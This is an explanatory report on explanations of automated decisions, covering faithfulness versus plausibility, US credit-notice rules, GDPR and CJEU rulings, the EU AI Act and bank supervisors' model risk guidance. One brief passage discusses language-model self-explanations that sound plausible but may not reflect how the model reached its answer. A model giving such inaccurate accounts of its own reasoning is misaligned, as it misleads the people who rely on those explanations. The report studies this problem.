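# Explanations of automated decisions: who demands them, and whether testing can assure their quality

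## What is an explanation of an automated decision, and what would it mean to assure it?

An explanation of an automated decision is a statement, for a particular audience, of why a computer system produced a given output or how the system behaves in general. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and public bodies face growing demands for explanations because many of them now use machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past data and can be too complex for anyone to read. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, likewise includes the audience in its definition of explainability, which is the property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour.

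Suppose a bank scores loan applications with such a model and turns one applicant down. She wants a short explanation. According to *Explaining why the computer says 'no'*, an article from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, she is likely to ask which factors raised her estimated risk of default and what she would need to change to get approved next time. The loan officer has to decide whether to stand by the refusal, and so needs to know whether this is the kind of case the model gets wrong. The bank's model validator, who checks the model independently of the people who built it, may have no interest in this applicant, but wants to know whether the model's general workings make sense and will still make sense next year. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on AI in finance, that financial supervisors want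 to judge whether a model's outputs are appropriate and to hold the firm accountable for them, including for unlawful discrimination.

These people can get quite different answers about the same model, all of them true. Jung and Bracke (2019), on a blog for Bank of England staff, describe a model that predicts default from data on 6 million UK mortgages. For a single borrower, they suggest, the main driver of predicted risk might be the high price of the house, but averaged over thousands of borrowers it was the age of the mortgage. Their plot of predicted risk against interest rate was a muddled scatter of dots, where a traditional model would have given a straight line. They thought it hard to know what the model would do at interest rates outside the range of the data without testing it.

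### Kinds of explanation

An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough that people can follow its actual calculation, as they can with a short decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that someone runs after building a model, usually because the model is too complex to read. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that weights some words of the input more heavily than others. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model reaches its output.

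Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision and a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. Customers mostly want local ones, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, while developers, validators and regulators care more about global ones.

Most of the discussion concerns three forms of explanation. A feature attribution gives each input feature, such as income or length of employment, a number for its contribution to the output. A counterfactual explanation states a change in the input that would have changed the decision, for instance that $5,000 more in income would have led to approval. A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer.

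Many explanations rely on a comparison that their readers never see. A lender that tells an applicant her income counted against her is comparing her with a reference profile. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that official guidance on US credit notices suggests two such profiles, the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark and the average for all applicants. The choice can change the answer without making it false. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 12 for length of employment. If applicants near the pass mark average 30 and 18, her largest shortfall is income. If all applicants average 24 and 22, her largest shortfall is length of employment.

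Writers disagree about vocabulary. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how, and note that NIST, the US standards institute, reverses the two. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers test explanations, treats the words as synonyms. This disagreement matters less than confusion about the properties people want explanations to have, which does real damage.

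### Correct, faithful, plausible, useful

Someone who calls an explanation "good" could mean that the decision behind it was correct, that the explanation is faithful (it accurately represents the model's behaviour), that it is plausible (it seems reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful), or that it is useful for some purpose of theirs. Any one of these can be false while the others are true.

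Suppose a credit bureau has wrongly recorded that an applicant is using nearly all her available credit. The model scores her as too risky, and the bank gives high credit use as its reason. The decision is wrong, but the explanation accurately describes what the model did with the data, sounds sensible, and gives her what she needs to find the mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an early proposal for counterfactual explanations, makes the general point that such statements describe what a system "believes", which need not match reality.

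Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate a failure of faithfulness with an invented system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's verdict on it. The system highlights random content words when the verdict is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People work better with this system than without it, because the more plausible-looking highlights go with the correct verdicts. Yet even when the verdict is correct, the explanation looks plausible and the user benefits, the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict. The case is extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg conclude more generally that any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance, so improved performance is no evidence of faithfulness.

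An explanation can fail on plausibility alone when the model has picked up a real but unfamiliar pattern. For example, a model might correctly predict that a small firm will default, based largely on the days of the week on which the firm pays its suppliers. A faithful attribution would rank that feature first. A loan officer might find this absurd, but it would give the validator something useful to investigate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch supervisors who observed that AI sometimes gives unintuitive results that turn out to estimate credit exposure better than traditional models do. An odd-looking explanation can also come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and, as Nauta and colleagues stress, nobody can tell which by looking at it.

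Finally, an explanation can be faithful to the model without being useful to the person who receives it. Suppose a lender correctly refuses an applicant and tells him, truthfully and reasonably, that he would have qualified with $5,000 more income. He can earn that much more only by changing jobs, but the model also counts length of employment, which a new job would reset to zero. He changes jobs, and the lender refuses him again. The counterfactual was faithful with everything else held constant, but he could not raise his income without also changing his length of employment. Barocas and colleagues use a version of this case to show that features in a model do not map neatly onto actions in the world.

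The most dangerous of these confusions is between plausibility and faithfulness, because a reader can see only whether an explanation is plausible. Anyone who could tell by inspection whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, presumably worse than no explanation, because a judge without one would at least know that something was missing.

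Language models make the problem worse because they are best at producing fluent, reasonable-sounding text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the possibility that training on human preferences could make self-explanations less faithful, and adds that most evaluations of self-explanations have tested their plausibility. Researchers still have no standard test for faithfulness. They cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

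### Evaluation and assurance

Evaluation means testing explanations against stated criteria, by computation or with people. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a stated claim holds in a stated context of use. Evaluation produces evidence, but assurance also requires an argument that this evidence is relevant to the claim, and that argument is easy to omit.

Suppose a vendor tells our bank that its explanation tool identified the true main reasons in 92% of test cases. The bank wants to claim that its refusal notices give applicants the true main reasons. Whether the figure supports that claim depends on the model, the population, the use and the threshold.

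The vendor may have run its test on a model other than the bank's. Jacovi and Goldberg expect a method's faithfulness to vary between models. A method might be faithful enough for a model that classifies film reviews but not for one that answers questions. Even a test on the bank's own model can go out of date, since some complex models update themselves automatically as new data arrive.

The population matters because complex models treat different cases differently. *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), the research behind the mortgage example above, found that explanations varied significantly between groups of loans. It did not measure faithfulness for each group, but its result is a good reason not to trust an average. A tool that is right for 97% of salaried applicants and 50% of self-employed ones would still score about 92% overall if one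 applicant in ten were self-employed. The relevant population here is refused applicants, since they receive the notices.

Use is the subtlest of the four. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation should claim and which comparisons would test that claim. Its example is an adverse action notice, in which a US creditor states its principal reasons for refusing credit or worsening its terms. An applicant has a short credit history and high credit use. Together these add 4 points to her risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A well-known attribution method splits the joint effect evenly, 2 points to each factor, so a notice limited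 to two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting her credit use alone would take 4 points off the score, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the entry for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

That notice is accurate about how responsibility divides among the factors, but it is a poor guide to what she should look into. Shanklin and colleagues show that an alternative rule, ranking factors by what would happen if each were corrected alone, also fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one of them then changes nothing, so the rule would leave both off the list. I think a high score on a faithfulness test therefore means little to the bank unless the test matches what its notices are for.

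The remaining question is where to set the threshold. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable to conclude "yes, to a certain extent", with the acceptable extent depending on the context and on who is assessing it. Jacovi and Goldberg, who call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", likewise want a standard for when a method is faithful enough to use. For a developer looking for bugs, 92% may be enough. In refusal notices, it would mean giving wrong reasons to about one applicant in twelve. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much the errors harm those applicants, which the test doesn't measure.

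The central question is whether test results alone can justify relying on an explanation, given a stated model, population, use and threshold, and, where they cannot, what other evidence could.

### Where the demand came from

Lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they had machine learning. The US Congress' *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) entitled refused applicants to a statement of the "specific reasons". Legislators hoped that applicants would learn where they fell short, and that having to explain refusals would make creditors less likely to discriminate. In 2016, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and lawyers began a long argument over whether it contains a right to an explanation. In August of the same year, DARPA, the US military's research agency, presented its explainable AI programme to prospective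 bidders.

Gunning's slides for that event, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describe the intended audience as an end user who depends on a system's decisions and has to know when to trust them. Gunning proposed to measure explanations by users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their task performance and the appropriateness of their trust, with extra credit if users could identify and correct errors. The list does not include faithfulness, and the nearest measure to it is a test of whether users can predict what the system will do. An explanation like Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights could have scored well on task performance.

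Gunning's plan included both inherently interpretable models and methods for explaining black boxes. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a critique of the field by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), the interpretable models became something of an afterthought as the programme brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream. Researchers produced these methods much faster than they tested them. Nauta and colleagues found 312 papers introducing a new explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence that the method worked, typically a few examples that looked right, and only one in five included a study with users.

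## What explanations does the law owe to people affected by automated decisions?

A US lender that refuses an applicant credit owes them its principal reasons, whether a computer or a loan officer made the decision. In the European Union, a person subject to a fully automated decision can ask how the system used their data to reach it. Neither right entitles the person to see the model. Both laws require the firm's explanation to be true, US credit law almost explicitly and EU law by implication, but they give the person little means of checking it.

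### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids creditors to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, and since 1976 it has also required them to give reasons. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, this duty applies when a creditor refuses an application, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. It applies whether or not the decision was automated. The creditor must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

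The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, officially interprets these rules in its *Comment for 1002.9*, which says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In this report's terms, the reasons must be faithful. In practice, the creditor may list only factors that its system really scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

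The first demand is easy to check against a list of the model's inputs, but the second is much harder because someone has to establish which of perhaps several hundred inputs mattered most. The CFPB accepts comparison with either of the two reference profiles described earlier, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. Both comparisons require a separate score for each factor, as on a points-based scorecard. A model whose inputs interact has no such scores until someone chooses how to calculate them.

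The rules do limit what a lender can give as its reasons. It cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. It must give the real reason even when the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as in the official example of the age of the applicant's car. If she passes the automated stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. The lender also cannot just pass on a credit bureau's list of the factors that lowered her credit score, since the bureau did not make the lending decision.

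They require little beyond that. The CFPB doubts that more than four reasons would help an applicant, and a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason. With a traditional scorecard, she could safely guess that she had not lived at her address for long enough. With a complex model, that guess could be the opposite of the truth even though the notice was accurate, because the model might penalise a long residence in combination with something else.

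### What the CFPB withdrew and what still binds

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to machine learning. One of them, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), states that lenders may not use models so opaque that they cannot identify the reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand one's own methods is no defence. An endnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that creditors must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. The endnote comes closer than anything in the official interpretation to an instruction that lenders test their explanations.

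The other circular, printed in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, dealt with the CFPB's own sample notice, which has a checklist of common reasons. Lenders may not tick the nearest box if it isn't the true reason. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rules, even if the lender regards profession as a guide to future income. If a card company cuts a customer's limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the company would have to specify the type of shop, its location or the goods. The circular cited a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of limiting customers' credit because they had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

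The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody was entitled to rely on guidance that had never been binding. It also said that much of its past guidance had gone beyond the statutes, but it made no such finding about these two circulars in particular. It left open the possibility of reissuing some of the documents.

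The withdrawal did not change the law, because the circulars had no legal force of their own and their central sentences about accuracy quoted Regulation B and its official interpretation. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B. According to the summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the new rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory results even if nobody intended them. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. The summary lists no changes to adverse action notices. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the amendments took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have challenged them in court, where the written arguments run until January 2027.

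A lender that sends inaccurate reasons therefore still breaks the law, but the CFPB no longer says explicitly that a lender relying on post-hoc explanations has to validate them. A careful lawyer would infer this requirement anyway, since it is hard to see how a lender could otherwise know that its reasons were accurate, but a lender that doesn't want to spend money on validation now has a slightly better excuse. It also faces less risk of a federal investigation, though state authorities, other federal regulators and applicants can still bring cases.

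### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person affected can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

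The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's recitals, the introductory passages that guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Scholars therefore argued for years over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations bind national courts, largely settled the matter in two cases about credit scores.

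The first is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit bureau involved. After receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ. She asked the bureau what information it held about her. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

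If that argument had succeeded, OQ could not have got an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given her one because lenders do not generally know how the bureau calculates its scores. The CJEU avoided this outcome by holding that the score can itself be the decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. A bureau in that position is making automated decisions, so it needs one of the three exceptions to produce scores and owes people information about the logic.

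The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns how much information people are owed about automated decisions that affect them. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

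So the company's account contradicted the decision it was supposed to explain. This is an unusually clear example of an apparently unfaithful explanation reaching the person affected, and CK could notice it only because the mismatch was so crude. If the company had given her a low score and a plausible list of the wrong factors, she would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Even with such an obvious contradiction, she made slow progress. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had not given her enough information, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the order, decided that the company had met its obligation, although it had told her nothing new.

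A Vienna court then asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court thought that only this much disclosure would let anyone verify the company's account, and worried that without verification the right would be useless, because a firm could supply false information.

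The CJEU agreed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result in their own case, because a person who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it. But the court defined the content of that explanation differently from the expert. The firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and complexity does not excuse the firm from explaining. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

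The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be faithful, so a firm that clearly describes a procedure other than the one it used has not complied. However, the explanation the court prefers is much harder to verify than the expert's list. CK could have tested a formula against a year of other people's scores, but she has no way to test a claim that a different address would have changed the result. When a firm objects that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case. Someone can then compare the explanation with the system, but only if the person has complained and pursued the case that far.

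The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a wider package. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the package's changes to AI law took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Newer EU rules for decisions that humans share

The word "solely" is an obvious weakness in Article 22. A bank can avoid the article by having an employee make a real decision, with the score as one consideration among several. Two newer laws cover such decisions.

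The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 applies through national laws, which were due to take effect on 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of a borrower's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The borrower can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The directive does not expressly require the explanation to be faithful, but a description of some other assessment would hardly count as an explanation of "the assessment".

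Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, such as those used for recruitment, credit scoring, education and access to public benefits. If a decision significantly affects someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

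This right is weaker than the GDPR's in one respect. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected candidate that software ranked the applications, that a manager interviewed the top ten, and that she came fortieth. That describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining why the software ranked her fortieth. An explanation's faithfulness to the model matters under Article 86 only if the "main elements" include the reasons for the model's output, and the text leaves this unclear.

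It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most obligations for high-risk systems, with those for stand-alone systems delayed until 2 December 2027. White & Case note that the postponement is limited to Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since the original date, 2 August 2026. An employer might claim that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, because the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is itself in Chapter III. The employee could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Her reading seems better, but a court would need to confirm it.

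Even if she is right, an employer may owe explanations about software before the Act obliges the software's supplier to help explain it. The supplier's duty to give its customers technical information relevant to explaining the output is also in Chapter III, so it does not apply until December 2027. The same gap arose in the SCHUFA case, where the credit bureau was in the supplier's position.

### Work and public services

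Most of the law on explanations developed around credit, but courts have applied similar ideas elsewhere. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, so the decisions were not fully automated. The court found the human involvement little more than symbolic, so Article 22 still applied, and it ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the logic behind the decisions.

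The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, makes that argument less important for people who work through apps. They can get an explanation of decisions that an automated system takes or merely supports, and the platform must give written reasons when it restricts, suspends or closes an account.

US job applicants have narrower rights. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders, but only when they act on a report from an outside agency. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four. The statute, as quoted in the Federal Register, defines these factors by "their effect on the credit score" and requires them to be listed in order of importance. This standard is more definite than Regulation B's "principal reasons" because it specifies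 what the ranking should measure. But it applies to the explanation of the score, not of the employer's decision. An employer that rejects applicants with a model it built itself, using only their application forms, does not have to give them reasons under this Act.

Public bodies must also comply with constitutional and human rights law. Houston's school district could dismiss teachers partly on the basis of scores from a private company's secret algorithm. The teachers could not recalculate their scores or detect errors in them. In 2017 a US federal court let them pursue a claim that this denied them due process, and the district later settled. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that flagged people as possible benefit fraudsters, partly because it was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government had not disclosed how the risk model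 worked, and people did not automatically learn that the system had flagged them. Both courts were concerned with whether outsiders could check the system. A notice with four short reasons does not allow them to do that.

### How the rules compare

California and South Korea limit the duty in different ways. In California, businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 with the privacy regulator's rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Consumers will be able to ask about the system's logic and how the business used its output in their case. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, people whose lives, safety or fundamental rights are significantly affected by AI should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind the result, as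 far as is technically and reasonably possible.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the person gets | Must it be faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | Refusing credit or worsening its terms, by person or machine | Principal reasons | Yes, almost expressly |
| US: Fair Credit Reporting Act | Adverse action using a credit score from a report | The score and its key factors, in order of effect | Yes, to the score |
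| EU: GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Procedure and principles actually applied, on request | By implication |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessment involving automated processing | Explanation of the assessment and its logic, on request | By implication |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on output from most listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the decision's main elements, on request | Unclear as to the model's reasons |
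| California privacy rules | Technology replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Logic and use of the output, on request | By implication |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | AI significantly affects life, safety or rights | Main criteria and principles | By implication, as far as feasible |

None of these rules specifies what error rate would make an explanation method a reasonable choice. A lender has to choose a method in advance for all its applicants, but if it gives the wrong principal reasons to one refused applicant in twelve, it has broken Regulation B in each of those cases, however accurate its explanations are on average.

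### Can technical explanations satisfy the law?

*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025), a conference paper on the AI Act and the GDPR, argues that rights to explanation are reassuring but misleading. Legal explanations assume that a decision has an intelligible cause and a justification. When a landlord evicts a tenant for not paying rent, for example, the missed payments are the cause and the lease provides the justification. The outputs of most machine-learning models can be explained only by statistical patterns. Even a faithful counterfactual explanation cannot establish that the decision was legitimate. To judge whether an explanation is legally adequate, the paper proposes a four-part framework that ties transparency to justification. It accepts that explanations may help people audit systems, but not that they can be the legal basis for holding anyone accountable.

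A defender of these rights can reply that legislators and courts have asked for much less than this. The CJEU wants a concise account, not the full computation. The CFPB does not require lenders to describe how a factor affected the decision. A lender can truthfully report that high credit use was one of its main reasons without reconstructing everything the model did. Regulation B has long applied the same standard to loan officers, whose reasoning nobody can inspect either.

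This reply counters the charge that the law demands the impossible, but it does less to show that firms will meet the more modest demand, because the choice of method can change which reasons are listed. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that, in legal settings, this ambiguity lets firms choose explanations that are hard to contest. A short explanation is easier to use but leaves out details the reader would need to check it. CK faced both problems. She needed something like the expert's list to verify the company's account and something like the CJEU's concise summary to understand it, and a single document is unlikely to serve both purposes well.

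Regimes also differ on what should happen when a firm cannot produce a faithful explanation. Under the CFPB's 2022 circular, the lender would have to give up the model. The CJEU likewise does not accept complexity as an excuse. South Korea's Act requires an explanation only to the extent feasible. That avoids demanding the impossible, but it also weakens the incentive to choose a model that people can follow, since a firm with a more opaque system may owe less of an explanation.

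The critics have a stronger case about justification. A true statement that a model marked someone down for her profession does not show that a lender should be allowed to count professions. Other rules have to settle that. German law, for instance, required the data behind a score to be demonstrably relevant to the prediction on the basis of a recognised statistical method, although the court that referred the SCHUFA case doubted whether the provision was compatible with the GDPR. A faithful reason still matters because it tells the applicant what to object to. In the United States, she could once have argued under Regulation B that counting professions was unlawful because it disadvantaged women without adequate justification. Under a new rule in force since July 2026, she has to argue that the lender meant to discriminate, unless the courts overturn the rule.

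## Why do bank supervisors, doctors and safety regulators ask for explanations?

Bank supervisors, doctors and aviation regulators want explanations mainly so that someone can catch a model's mistakes before they do serious damage. A bank might lose money on bad loans, an insurer might charge too little to cover its claims, and a patient might get the wrong treatment. An explanation reduces these risks only if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, yet supervisors' guidance rarely tells firms how to check that it does.

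### What worries bank supervisors

Supervisors have long dealt with banks' statistical models through model risk management, the validation, monitoring and governance that a bank or insurer uses to limit harm from faulty or misused models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidance on it from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors. Only a couple mention explainability, but the guidance makes demands that a bank could hardly meet without it. Directors have to understand models well enough to challenge them. Developers have to document a model's assumptions and logic, and an independent validator has to judge whether it is conceptually sound. If a model predicts small firms' defaults from the days on which they pay their suppliers, for example,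 the validator has to know that before judging whether it makes sense.

A flawed model is especially dangerous when a bank uses it to calculate how much capital it must hold to absorb losses, because the bank could hold too little and nobody might notice until the losses arrived. In a 2001 consultation on letting banks use their own models of credit risk, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a "black box" that staff did not understand well gave no grounds for confidence in its estimates. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has since used machine learning for this purpose. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also worry that opaque models could add to risks across the financial system.

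Most guidelines require more scrutiny of riskier models and treat complexity as a source of risk, so a bank faces the strictest demands for the models it is least able to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, but it gives banks a reason to choose simpler models.

Sometimes a bank can't explain a model because it bought the model from someone else. Supervisors disagree about what the bank should do then. Japan's guidelines accept that it may have to validate the model using the best information available. Under the rules of the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, a firm that doesn't fully understand a bought-in model must treat it as unfit for purpose.

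### A proposal to accept less explainable models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that current explanation techniques can solve the problem, and they list five limitations. Explanations can be unfaithful, they can mislead while looking plausible, and there is no accepted measure of whether they are correct or complete. A small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation, and an explanation may not hold for a wider population.

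They still want banks to use these techniques, preferably several together, and to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. But they also propose a waiver that would let a supervisor allow a model that falls short of the usual standard of explainability, if the shortfall is limited and the model performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would have to test often whether the model's outputs stay consistent, monitor them, and strengthen human oversight. It might also need circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme conditions. If the model could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using it as soon as flaws appeared.

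Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest tighter limits for models that calculate capital. Supervisors could permit complex models only for certain kinds of risk and loan, or apply a stricter output floor. An output floor stops a bank's own model from reducing its capital requirement too far below the figure that standard rules would give. If the standard figure is €100 million and the floor is 80%, a bank whose model produces €60 million would still have to hold €80 million.

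The floor's great advantage is that it works even if nobody understands the model. However, it only limits the damage from underestimating risk. If the bank uses the same model to decide on loan applications, it could have plenty of capital and still send applicants the wrong reasons for its decisions.

A more basic problem with the waiver is that a supervisor would first have to decide that the shortfall in explainability was limited, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that there is no accepted way to measure how correct an explanation is. The supervisor would probably rely on how well the model had performed instead. That may be reasonable, but it is a different justification from the one set out for the waiver. Waivers may also be less necessary than they seem, since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Canadian work suggesting that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable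 ones.

### The United States and Canada move apart

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, one of the six documents in that review. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, still calls for validators to assess whether a model is conceptually sound. For some models, this may mean examining the theory behind them, but the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A validator could therefore compare a complex model's predictions with those of another model without trying to explain either.

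SR 26-2 is also unenforceable. The regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They could presumably act against a lender that sent applicants false reasons because it had never checked its explanation method. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks have to decide for themselves which controls suit these systems.

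On the same day, the OCC, which regulates national banks, withdrew its own handbook on the subject (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that handbook had required someone to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. SR 26-2's section on validation has no equivalent requirement. The OCC said the regulators planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the new guidance leaves out.

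Canada has moved in the other direction. OSFI, its federal supervisor of banks and insurers, has issued *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers every kind of model, including AI. Firms that responded to the draft asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added it for each stage of a model's life. People independent of the developers should review each model, which may include checking whether it is explainable enough for its intended use and whether its outputs are "appropriately explainable". The level of explainability required may vary with the model's purpose and autonomy, the regulations that apply to it and its effect on customers.

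OSFI names no test for this, so two competent reviewers could disagree about the same model without either breaching the guideline. The guideline also allows a firm to approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating safeguards, or if the model's "stakeholder group" justifies using it. OSFI's definition of stakeholders includes the people who built the model and those who want to use it. In this respect Canada's guideline is more permissive than the waiver Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, because the firm need not show that the model performs better than a simpler one.

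### What firms say they want

Surveys suggest that explainability matters to financial firms, but the answers depend partly on who is asking. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance, which represents financial firms, and the consultancy EY. They describe explainability both as the top AI issue that firms raised with regulators and as the top AI issue that firms and regulators discussed. The result could mean that firms want better explanations, or that they want regulators to stop demanding them. The institute has an interest in how regulators treat its members, and a consultancy can sell advice on the problem, so the survey is weak evidence that firms want explanations for their own sake.

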